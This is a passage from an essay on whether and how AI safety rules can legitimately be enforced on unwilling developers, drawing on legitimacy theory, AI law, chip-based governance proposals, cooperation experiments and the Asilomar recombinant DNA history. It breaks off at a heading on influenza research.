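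The arrangement should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Voters in the twelve democracies can elect a government that repeals the law. A thirteenth democracy, whose developers can no longer buy chips, has not consented. The five companies don't have any state's consent either. Governments may have let them go ahead, but failing to intervene does not amount to approval.

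*Minimal moral acceptability* requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, including physical security and subsistence. Both enforcers probably meet this standard, unless cutting off a developer also shuts down a hospital that uses its models. The democracies need closer watching because they could also use their police forces and armies.

*Comparative benefit* requires the institution to provide something that people couldn't otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. The five companies therefore have a weaker case for private enforcement the more willing legislatures are to act. The democracies have to show that their ban reduces the danger even if Chinese developers continue their work on Chinese chips.

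*Institutional integrity* requires that what an institution does broadly match its stated goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and UN bodies didn't follow their own oversight procedures. The five companies would fail this criterion if one skipped its tests and the other four kept renting it machines. The democracies would fail it if they quietly exempted their own military laboratories.

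*Accountability and openness.* Somebody must be able to compare the institution's conduct with a standard and penalize it if it falls short. It matters who holds that power. The World Bank was highly accountable to its largest donors, which did little for the people its rules affected. The five companies likewise answer to their shareholders. Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to justify controversial policies publicly and to give outsiders enough information to dispute both the policies and the choice of whom the institution answers to. They suggest borrowing the domestic-law practice of publishing draft rules for comment. The twelve democracies could extend the right to comment to foreign developers, which have no vote there.

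The democracies do much better on these criteria, and their weakest point is their treatment of outsiders. But for Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more criteria it meets, and one failure doesn't automatically disqualify it. In extraordinary circumstances, it might fail one or two and still be legitimate if nothing better is feasible, the situation without it is grim enough, and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. A defender of the five companies would rely on this exception, but to qualify, the companies would have to be working to put their power under public control, not just promising to use it well.

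Buchanan and Keohane designed the standard for institutions that generally don't wield coercive power, which limits the kinds of enforcement it can justify. Withholding chips resembles the trade penalties that the WTO can authorise, but bombing a data centre would need a stronger justification than the standard provides. In a later lecture Keohane adapted the standard to places with neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public, so it may also apply to other unusual enforcers.

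### Companies as judges of their own safety

The five companies are imaginary, but real ones already govern their own safety practices. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of overseeing AI, or proposed models for it, and rates each from "strong" to "failing" on several measures. His measure of legitimacy is whether an arrangement publicly justifies its decisions in terms that those subject to them could reasonably accept. On this measure, he rates American regulation of medical AI "adequate", the EU AI Act "strained", and only the voluntary commitments of frontier developers "failing".

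His grounds are that no democratic body authorised the commitments, and that the companies choose which risks count, design the tests and interpret the results. White House officials negotiated a set of commitments with company executives in 2023, without public deliberation or legislation. (The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary too.)

Rost is one analyst rating a handful of cases, and he says others could reasonably disagree about the borderline ones. Only one of his two grounds is enough to answer the question he set. A company could give excellent public reasons for a policy that nobody authorised, so the lack of authorisation doesn't answer that question by itself. But when a company writes the test and also judges whether it has passed, outsiders can't tell whether its reasons are good. The rating concerns companies that restrain themselves.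 A company that imposed its own policy on rivals would have a harder case to make, because those rivals had no part in writing it.

Steingrüber and Baum look at power over users instead, and take the example of an assistant whose built-in values make it refuse to buy its owner meat. If the owner can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, nobody has coerced her. If everyone has to shop through that one assistant, somebody has. Anyone who wants to defend democratic control as a protection against such coercion has to establish four claims:

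1. People who set an AI's values can coerce its users.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Experts working alone could neither avoid it nor justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all of them. A vote, for example, needs rules that some people may reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply might agree on so little that the result would hardly restrain an AI system. And experts might avoid coercion by keeping several different systems on the market, so that users could always leave.

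Their paper isn't about binding developers, but its point about leaving applies here too. If a cloud company turns away a developer who can rent elsewhere, it hasn't coerced anyone, and for the same reason it hasn't enforced anything. Enforcement works only when developers have nowhere else to go, so an effective enforcer can't defend itself by saying they were free to leave. It has to justify the coercion.

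The most familiar justification for enforcing AI safety on unwilling developers is that a legislature voted for it. A developer could reply, following Steingrüber and Baum, that it never accepted the legislature's rules. That reply sounds weak from a company that relies on the same legislature's laws to protect its patents and enforce its contracts.

### A few legislatures and a worldwide industry

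The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

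The American state laws are milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The Commission could fine a developer with worldwide sales of $20 billion as much as $600 million, but California would need 600 violations to fine it that much. Rost points out that SB 53 also gives the state no authority over whether a company releases a model.

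About 450 million people live in the EU and about 70 million in the three states, together roughly 6 per cent of the world's population. The other 94 per cent use the same models and face the same dangers, and none of them voted for these legislatures.

A common defence of Europe's AI rules is that companies accept them by choosing to sell there, as foreign carmakers do. But Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state freely consents to join the WTO, and a developer that would lose hundreds of millions of potential customers by staying out of Europe could raise the same doubt about its own consent. It could also argue that its consent counts for less than a state's because it had no seat at the negotiations. It is still better off than the imaginary country in the MIRI draft, which the coalition would restrict even if it sold nothing abroad.

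California has a further claim because several leading developers are headquartered there. A government that hosts a dangerous activity is usually best placed to control it, and outsiders could fairly complain if it didn't try. *Defining the demos* supports a similar conclusion for every electorate. If a community may run its own affairs but not injure others, it may surely stop a company on its territory from injuring others on its behalf.

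These defences work better for some rules than for others, because one electorate's consent does less to justify a law the more that law denies to outsiders. A duty to publish a safety plan takes almost nothing from a user in Brazil and may protect her. If California banned large training runs, she too would lose future medicines and tools, and she couldn't vote the state's legislators out.

Even a strong democratic mandate can weaken as a law is implemented. Rost considers the AI Act the most democratically authorised AI law in the world but rates its legitimacy as strained, partly because private standards bodies without comparable authorisation turn words such as "fairness" into technical specifications. Implementation has also been slow. By early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both national authorities the Act requires, and the EU has since deferred some of the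 Act's main duties.

In the United States, the dispute is about which electorate should decide. A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing officials to draft a federal law that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. An executive order can't invalidate a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

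Supporters of pre-emption have a respectable democratic argument that, because AI is a national industry, 39 million Californians shouldn't set its rules for 340 million Americans. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also prefers a single federal standard to a patchwork of state ones. But this argument supports a federal safety law, not pre-emption without one. Trump revoked the previous administration's federal safety requirements in January 2025, and Rost describes SB 53 as partly filling the gap. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, the decision would go back to the developers, Californians would lose their say, and other Americans would gain very little.

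### Ways to supply consent

An enforcer that lacks a mandate can sometimes get one. The most familiar way is for a legislature to delegate the work by statute. The statute could let an agency design a test and halt any training run that fails it. It could also order cloud companies to refuse untested developers, much as banks must freeze the accounts of people under sanctions. The cloud company in the earlier example would still cut off its competitor, but it would be carrying out a public decision that voters could reverse and the competitor could challenge in court.

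Buchanan and Keohane warn that when a chain of delegation grows too long, the public's control becomes nominal. A vague instruction to "make AI safe" would leave nearly every decision to officials, so the statute should at least say which developers it covers, what the agency may do to them and how they can appeal. The British government's AI Security Institute shows what happens without a statute. According to Rost, ministers set it up by their own decision, and its mandate changed twice in fifteen months. It tests frontier models only when companies agree to provide them, and it can't stop a release.

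Ball would put private organisations between the government and the developers. A legislature would authorise a commission to license several private overseers, each with expertise and demonstrated independence from the industry. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety standards and submit to an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The overseer could withdraw this protection if the developer broke the standards, and the commission could revoke the overseer's licence.

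Ball hopes that competition between overseers would keep costs down and encourage better methods. It might also encourage developers to look for the most lenient overseer, so the commission must be able to close an overseer down. The public's consent reaches the developer only indirectly, through the statute, the commission and the overseer. Because joining is voluntary, the scheme isn't enforcement. A developer that would refuse safety measures even if all its rivals accepted them could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. A legislature could make certification compulsory, but Ball doesn't propose that.

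States that distrust one another may each want a veto over new rules for AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how engineers might build such a veto into AI chips. A secure processor on each chip would check the chip's activity against a set of rules. For instance, it might block the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if every "approver", probably a major state or bloc, had signed them with its cryptographic key. Smaller states could share a key.

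The veto would prevent any government from tightening the rules against a rival or abandoning them overnight. But the approver most willing to take risks would decide how strict the rules could become. The veto also protects states, not developers or citizens. A dictatorship among the approvers would sign on behalf of people it never consulted, which is the flaw Buchanan and Keohane find in state consent generally.

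Permission can also expire, so that an enforcer has to keep asking for it. Proposals differ on what happens if nobody renews it. In Ackerman's scheme for emergencies, the restrictions end. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each set of rules might last three months, and the chips would lock if no new rules replaced them. Either side could therefore gain by refusing to negotiate, since deadlock would free developers under the first scheme and stop them under the second. Aarne and Petrie worry especially about a state that has secretly broken the controls on its own chips, because it could withhold its signature and disable everyone else's chips.

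Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules, while changes would still need all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three approvers, each independently willing to sign 90 per cent of the time. If every extension needed all three, the chips would get through four renewals in a row only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent if a majority were enough. But any two approvers could still threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third gave way. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a permanent minimum of permitted computing, which they compare to a bill of rights, though they expect it to be very hard to build at first.

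Finally, an enforcer can act first and ask for approval later. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army without waiting for Congress, and that August Congress approved what he had done. Similarly, under the law of agency, someone who acts for another person without permission can avoid liability if that person learns the important facts and then approves.

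Ratification after the fact amounts to consent only if the people asked can safely refuse and their refusal would change something. Like later review by a court, it suits a short halt to a training run but not a pivotal act, which no vote could undo. Legislators might also be afraid to vote against the only group that still had advanced AI.

### If legislatures are too slow

Most of these devices need a legislature, and developers release new models much faster than legislatures pass laws. Ball estimates that a capability that is expensive today will be about ten times cheaper within a year or so, which will put it within reach of many more people. He also notes that legal thresholds based on computing power missed some of the first reasoning models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training. The history of the AI Act supports his point. The Commission proposed the Act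 in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and without specific rules for general-purpose models, and gained the power to enforce such rules more than five years later.

Legislatures can act quickly when they are frightened. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, which ran to hundreds of pages, in under a week. But by then people could see the epidemic, and a loss of control over AI might come without such warning.

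A legislature could decide before an emergency who may halt a training run, on what evidence and for how long. When an emergency came, an official would only have to apply the law, which might take only hours. The law might be out of date, but an official who can stop a run for thirty days doesn't need a perfect definition of a dangerous model. A private enforcer could still argue that no such law exists where it is needed, but that argument would justify only a brief halt.

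Governments also sometimes act quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and the governor vetoed it. A company that then imposed the bill's terms on its rivals would have been overruling an elected governor because it disagreed with his decision. Industry lobbying may have caused the veto, but Californians could elect a different governor, whereas they would have had no vote on the company.

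## Experiments on when people accept imposed enforcement

A legislature may give an enforcer the right to bind developers, but it can't guarantee that they will comply. Economists have studied for decades how people respond to rules and penalties, mostly through experiments in which small groups of volunteers play games for real money. These experiments usually measure compliance, but a few come closer to measuring acceptance because the researchers kept the penalty the same and changed only who chose it.

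### The public goods game

Most of the experiments use some form of the public goods game, in which players choose between their own gain and the good of the group. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a typical version. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide, without consulting one another, how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put in nothing. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gives it up.

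If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If one player, Anna, keeps her 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, she also gets 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the project, for a total of 44, and the others end up with 24 each. Every player earns more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do. The developers in the earlier example who skipped a month of safety tests faced the same kind of choice.

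In another version, players see what the others contributed and can then pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment destroys three of the target's tokens. If the three contributors spend 2 tokens each on punishing Anna, she loses 18.

| What happens | Each contributor has | Each free rider has |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four contribute | 32 | – |
| Anna keeps her tokens | 24 | 44 |
| Anna keeps her tokens and the other three punish her | 22 | 26 |
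| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

Anna would now have done better to contribute. But each of the others has paid 2 tokens to punish her. A selfish player would leave the punishing to somebody else, but many people punish anyway.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could produce high rates of cooperation over many rounds without penalties.

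### Punishing people who did their share

Herrmann and his colleagues ran both versions with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, keeping groups together for ten rounds of each. Without punishment, contributions dwindled almost everywhere. The average contribution in Boston was 18 tokens with punishment and 9.3 without it. In Melbourne the figures were 14.1 and 4.9, in Athens they were 5.7 and 6.4, and in Muscat they hardly differed. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no statistically significant difference in the other five.

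In some of these cities, players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had about as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment and think much of it was revenge. Players punished in one round tended to spend more on antisocial punishment in the next. They never learned who had punished them, but generous contributors were the obvious people to suspect.

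Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment. This punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The results from sixteen groups of students show that penalties that work well in Boston may fail elsewhere, but they don't establish that these attitudes caused the behaviour.

A company that cuts off a rival's computing power resembles a player who punishes another. The rival may retaliate, and its first target might be the most careful developer in the field. Herrmann and his co-authors see the damage from such revenge as one reason modern societies leave punishment to the state.

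People will sometimes create a central enforcer for themselves. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could give their power to punish to another group member. Free riding persisted in groups whose members all kept that power. Groups could sustain cooperation when contributors who didn't want to punish anyone gave their power to members willing to punish for the common good.

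A central enforcer also has to know who broke the rule. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016), one player had the sole right to punish but only imperfect information about what the others had done. Antisocial punishment disappeared, but cooperation didn't increase. *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2015) likewise found that the success of central punishment depended partly on how well players could observe one another's contributions. An AI enforcer that couldn't tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one would have the same difficulty, even if developers widely accepted its authority.

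### Joining a group that has penalties

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose between a community in which members could punish one another and one in which they couldn't. Players were wary of punishment at first. According to UPI's *Punishment linked to profits, says study* (2006), the community without punishment attracted people who exploited the others. Players then moved to the community with punishment, where they cooperated strongly, until the other one was deserted.

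People who dislike the idea of enforcement may therefore change their minds once they have seen the alternative. But every player subject to the penalties had chosen to be, and nobody could stay in one community and profit from the project in the other. A developer that refuses safety tests, by contrast, still benefits if everyone else's caution prevents a catastrophe.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied what happens when outsiders do share the benefit. Of the 164 people they recruited in Amsterdam, 88 played a game in which they could form an organisation that would make its members contribute all their points to a shared project. In each of 20 rounds, players in groups of four said whether they were willing to join. Those who were willing then voted on whether to go ahead, and a single vote against stopped it. The organisation's members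 split a cost of 2 points. Anyone who hadn't volunteered could contribute nothing and still collect a full share from the project.

Suppose three players are willing to form an organisation, and each point contributed gives every player 0.4 points. If they form it, each member gets 24 points minus a third of its cost, or about 23.3, while the outsider can get 44. The members still get more than the 20 points they would each have if nobody contributed. Purely self-interested players would probably accept, and the paper's theory predicts organisations of exactly this size.

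When three of the four players were willing, they formed an organisation only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when all four were willing. With a higher return of 0.65 per point, the figures were 37 and 91 per cent. About three quarters of all the organisations that players formed included the whole group.

In the version with the lower return, the option to form an organisation roughly doubled average contributions, from 5.0 to 10.6 points out of 20. In the version with the higher return, people contributed a lot even without that option, and the increase was not statistically significant.

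Some groups disciplined a player who dropped out: the other three rejected the smaller organisation and cut their contributions sharply. The player who had left usually came back in the next round.

This behaviour is a problem for any plan in which a few careful AI companies bind themselves and hope that others will follow. The careful companies may refuse to be bound while a rival stays free, even if going ahead would leave them better off. Scientists have sometimes bound themselves before others agreed to, so such a plan could still work. An enforcer who could compel the last company to join would remove the obstacle, and the willing companies might welcome that. But players in the Amsterdam experiment couldn't compel anyone, so it gives no evidence about how an unwilling fourth player would have behaved if compelled.

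### Voting for a rule

To test whether consent itself changes behaviour, researchers must compare people under the same rule who acquired it in different ways. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) made this comparison in *Institutions and Behavior*, using 276 undergraduates at Brown University. The students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs drawn from groups of four. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10.

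After ten rounds, cooperation had fallen to 7 per cent. Each group then voted on a fine that would reduce a lone defector's payoff from 60 points to 48. A computer randomly determined whether the votes counted. If they didn't count, it randomly imposed the fine or left the game unchanged. Some groups therefore had the fine because they voted for it, and others because the computer imposed it.

In the next round, 72 per cent of players cooperated when their group had chosen the fine, 50 per cent when the fine was imposed, and 15 per cent when the computer left the game unchanged.

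Part of the gap arose because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who are inclined to cooperate anyway, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared people who had voted the same way. Among supporters of the fine, 82 per cent cooperated when the vote had decided the outcome and 58 per cent when the computer had. Among opponents, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent.

The opponents matter most for AI because they correspond to the unwilling developers. At first, opponents who lost a fair vote were no more willing to cooperate than those overruled by a computer. Those who lost the vote were more cooperative a few rounds later, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated, but that difference faded. Only 17 opponents played under a fine their own group had chosen, so a larger experiment might find a different result. The fine itself clearly affected opponents, since only one of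 the 26 in groups where the computer left the game unchanged cooperated at first.

Later work makes the benefit of voting look smaller and less general. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) reanalysed the Brown data, weighting supporters and opponents by their shares of all voters. This reduced the gap between chosen and imposed fines from a raw 22 percentage points to 13.

They also ran a new experiment with 216 students at the University of York, who added up numbers for 20 minutes. Groups of three received either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. In some groups the students voted on the method, and in others a computer chose it. Payment per answer made people work much harder, but whether they had voted for it made no statistically significant difference. After the same reweighting, students who had voted averaged 44.6 correct answers, compared with 41.0 for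 those who hadn't.

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei suggest that voting may matter only when the best choice depends on what other people will do. At York, nobody's pay depended on anyone else's work. At Brown, even with the fine, cooperation paid only if a player thought her partner was at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate too. Voting for the fine may have given players that confidence. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because telling members of a group the computer had overruled how the majority had voted made no difference.

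If the explanation is right, a democratic mandate would do most to win over developers who would accept a safety measure if they could count on their rivals to follow it. It would do less to win over developers who think the measure is mistaken.

The best evidence for imposing rules without asking comes from an experiment on groups of uncooperative people. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) first had people play an ordinary public goods game, then grouped together those who had contributed little. These groups generally obeyed a demanding rule with high fines when the researchers imposed it, and gained more from it than cooperative groups did. But when groups could vote to change the rules, the uncooperative ones more often rejected stricter rules that would have made them richer.

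Reluctant AI developers might do the same if they voted on their own regulation. However, Eriksson and Strimling knew the strict rule would help because they had set the payoffs, and no one enforcing rules on AI developers can currently be that sure.

Some opposition may come from confusion. At Brown, students with higher maths scores were more likely to vote for the fine. In a later review of such experiments, Dal Bó reports that support for efficient rules may depend on how well voters understand their situation. This is a reason to explain a measure well, but, as Estlund would point out, it doesn't justify overruling everyone who remains unconvinced.

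Heavy penalties may partly make up for the lack of a vote. Kosfeld and colleagues describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which mild penalties failed to secure compliance when the researchers imposed them, but worked much better when players chose them. Eriksson and Strimling imposed heavy fines, and people generally complied. An enforcer that could take away a developer's chips might likewise get the developer to comply without accepting the enforcement.

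### Who punishes, and how

Who enforces the rules also matters outside university laboratories. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, had Ugandan farmers play a public goods game in which a monitor could punish them. The farmers responded more to a monitor they had elected than to one chosen at random. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) gives the sample as 1,543 members of 50 producer cooperatives, so the farmers had working relationships outside the game.

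A lottery is a fairly neutral way to choose a monitor. None of these farmers faced a monitor who had appointed himself, or whose own business would gain if theirs failed. An AI company that cut off a rival's computing power would be in that position, and people would probably resist it more than a monitor picked by lot, though this is an inference from the experiment.

*Punishment*, a research review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders could punish members of a group. The punishments promoted cooperation when leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from the punishments. A developer that polices its rivals could hardly avoid profiting, so there is a practical as well as a moral reason to give the job to someone else.

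Punishing too many people can also undermine a rule. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) tested penalties imposed on a whole group because one member had failed to contribute. The penalties were ineffective overall, and most players called them unfair. Cutting off a whole country's supply of advanced chips because one of its companies evades safety tests would be a similar penalty.

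People also care about how someone arrived at a decision that hurts them. In the experiment in *Let the Market Decide*, a powerful buyer could trade with one of several sellers, who could retaliate by harming the buyer if they felt cheated. Sellers retaliated significantly less against bad terms set by a competitive auction than against identical terms the buyer had dictated.

The criminologist Lorraine Mazerolle and her colleagues tested the effects of fair treatment by police in a field experiment in Queensland, Australia, published in 2013. Police ran 60 roadside operations to test drivers for alcohol, and in half of them, chosen at random, officers followed a script. They explained the purpose of the test, said they weren't singling anyone out, and invited drivers to give their views. In questionnaires that drivers mailed back, those who had heard the script had a better opinion of the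 police and reported more willingness to comply. But most drivers didn't return the questionnaire, and those who did reported attitudes, which may not match their later conduct.

A similar trial in Scotland had the opposite result, and drivers in the group meant to be treated more fairly were less satisfied with the police. Perhaps the officers delivered the message badly, or perhaps Scottish drivers were already content with the service. Either way, a script about fairness doesn't reliably lead people to accept enforcement.

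### Which conditions have support

Together, the experiments suggest that enforcement goes more smoothly when those bound by it have chosen the enforcer, when the enforcer obeys its own rule, when penalties are predictable, and when the people it punishes get a hearing. Researchers have tested some of these conditions far more directly than others.

The best-supported condition is that people choose the rule or who enforces it. The Ugandan study directly compared elected monitors with randomly selected ones, and the Brown study compared a chosen rule with an imposed one. Both found that choice helped, although at Brown the immediate benefit came entirely from people who already favoured the rule.

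None of these studies compared an enforcer that obeyed its own rule with one that exempted itself. The closest evidence is that the Amsterdam players refused to bind themselves while someone else stayed free. A company that trained large models while stopping others from doing so would resemble the outsider who collects 44 points from members who get 23. Developers would probably resent that more than a ban that applied to everyone, but this is an inference.

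The case for predictability is also inferred, from a comparison of two games. Players at Brown knew the exact fine before they chose, and the fine increased cooperation. Players in Herrmann's game could be punished for anything, including generosity, and the punishments sometimes failed to increase cooperation. But the games differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that predictability caused the different results.

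In police trials, researchers have tested only a very limited kind of hearing, with mixed results. Drivers in Queensland could express an opinion but still had to take the breath test. A developer facing a halt to its training run would want a hearing that could change the decision, and the police trials don't show how much that would improve compliance.

### From students and farmers to companies and states

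The Brown students earned about $25 for a little over half an hour, and nobody's livelihood depended on the result. A frontier developer might lose billions by obeying a rule, which gives it far more reason to look for a way out. It can also lobby the enforcer, sue, move abroad or hide what it is doing, options the students didn't have. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well developers would comply with an imposed rule.

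On the other hand, companies might tolerate free riders more readily than students do. The players in the Amsterdam experiment rejected profitable agreements because someone else would have gained more. A board that cared only about its own returns might accept such an agreement, as the theory predicts, so a partial coalition of AI companies could be easier to form than the experiment suggests.

Governments can retaliate far more harshly than laboratory players who take three tokens from each other, and no authority above them reliably punishes revenge. Herrmann and his co-authors found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law, but this finding may not apply between states. Their measure describes how citizens see their own courts and police, and their participants were undergraduates playing anonymously with strangers rather than diplomats.

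A larger difference is that the players at Brown and in Amsterdam knew that cooperation helped the group, because the instructions gave the payoffs. AI developers disagree about whether there is a catastrophe to prevent and whether a given measure would prevent it. A developer that rejects a rule because it considers the danger imaginary isn't a free rider in the sense used in these experiments, and the experiments offer little evidence about how to win it over.

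Small shortfalls in cooperation also do little harm in these games. Boston's students, the most cooperative of the 16 groups, contributed 90 per cent of their tokens on average, and the missing 10 per cent reduced their earnings very little. Suppose instead that each of ten developers had a 90 per cent chance of complying with a ban on dangerous training runs, independently of the others. All ten would comply only 35 per cent of the time. If a single violation could cause a catastrophe, that level of cooperation would be far too low.

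## Earlier cases in science and international security

The volunteers in these experiments risked a few dollars. The biologists, nuclear exporters and governments in the five cases below had much more at stake, and real reasons to disobey, when a small group set limits for everyone else. These cases have no control groups, so they can't isolate causes as the Brown experiment did.

### Biologists stop their own experiments

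In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object. Laboratories usually worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that it might spread tumour genes. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed the experiment, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

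By 1973 the technique had become much easier. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into its hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge, and he chose the scientists who met to plan a response. Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself independently. The eleven signatories conceded that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

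The Academy's endorsement gave the signatories standing but no power over anyone. Several of them worked in the field and promised to stop their own experiments too. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, gave up experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum supporting the letter's aims. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that the letter was pompous. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, yet everyone observed the moratorium. That is easier to believe of academic biology than of most fields, because scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, which would expose a violation.

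In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Paul Berg, the biochemist who chaired the organizing committee, had the final say over the invitations. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the work wisely on their own and that the public had to take part, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their rules. Donald Fredrickson, later director of the National Institutes of Health, thought this made them more determined to reach agreement themselves.

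The organisers spent that night writing a statement that allowed most work to resume under safeguards. The meeting approved it the next day, with four or five hands raised against it. James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause, were among the opponents. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording.

Until then the biologists' restraint had been voluntary. Enforcement began the following day, when a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money. Detailed guidelines in 1976 prescribed precautions for each kind of experiment, from ordinary good practice (level P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers (P4). The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could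 punish violations by withholding funding.

Congress never turned the guidelines into a statute. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes how a bill sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy died in a House committee, and how New York's governor vetoed a state bill after biologists lobbied hard against it.

### Seven residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts

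Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy and that "they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him and adds that the recommendations came from the people who stood to gain most from lenient rules. It also criticizes the agenda for excluding ethics, the deliberate misuse of biology, and the deliberate release of modified organisms, later the subject of a worldwide dispute over genetically modified crops. The participants knew a great deal about laboratory accidents, but they also decided for everyone else that these accidents were the main concern.

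In Cambridge this complaint became a political fight. A Harvard committee had concluded that recombinant DNA research would be safe at the university, and The Harvard Crimson's *Town-Gown Relations* recalls that most people there thought this would settle the matter. Mayor Alfred Vellucci disagreed. At a public hearing in June 1976, he told Harvard's delegation to "Refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, including him, were laypeople (transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). Two weeks later the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it by three months.

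The council also set up a review board of seven residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. None of them had any experience of biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, Cambridge Day reports. They then agreed that the research should go ahead under safeguards adapted from the NIH guidelines. In 1977 the council made these safeguards law by a unanimous vote. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci voted in favour. (The National Library of Medicine's account says that no local proposal of this kind ever became law, but this one did.)

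Harvard's committee and the residents' board both approved the research, but only the board's approval ended the dispute. This is the best evidence in the five cases that people care who decides, even when the decision is much the same. It isn't conclusive, because the board asked for stricter precautions than the NIH did, and people had half a year to calm down.

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, describe the ordinance as the most restrictive in the country. They argue that, after an open process that involved the city's residents, it unexpectedly created a friendly environment for biotechnology companies.

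Civil society groups, scientists and academics made the same complaint fifty years later, according to a news item carried by the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*. They challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from a 2025 meeting held in the spirit of Asilomar.

### Two pauses in influenza research

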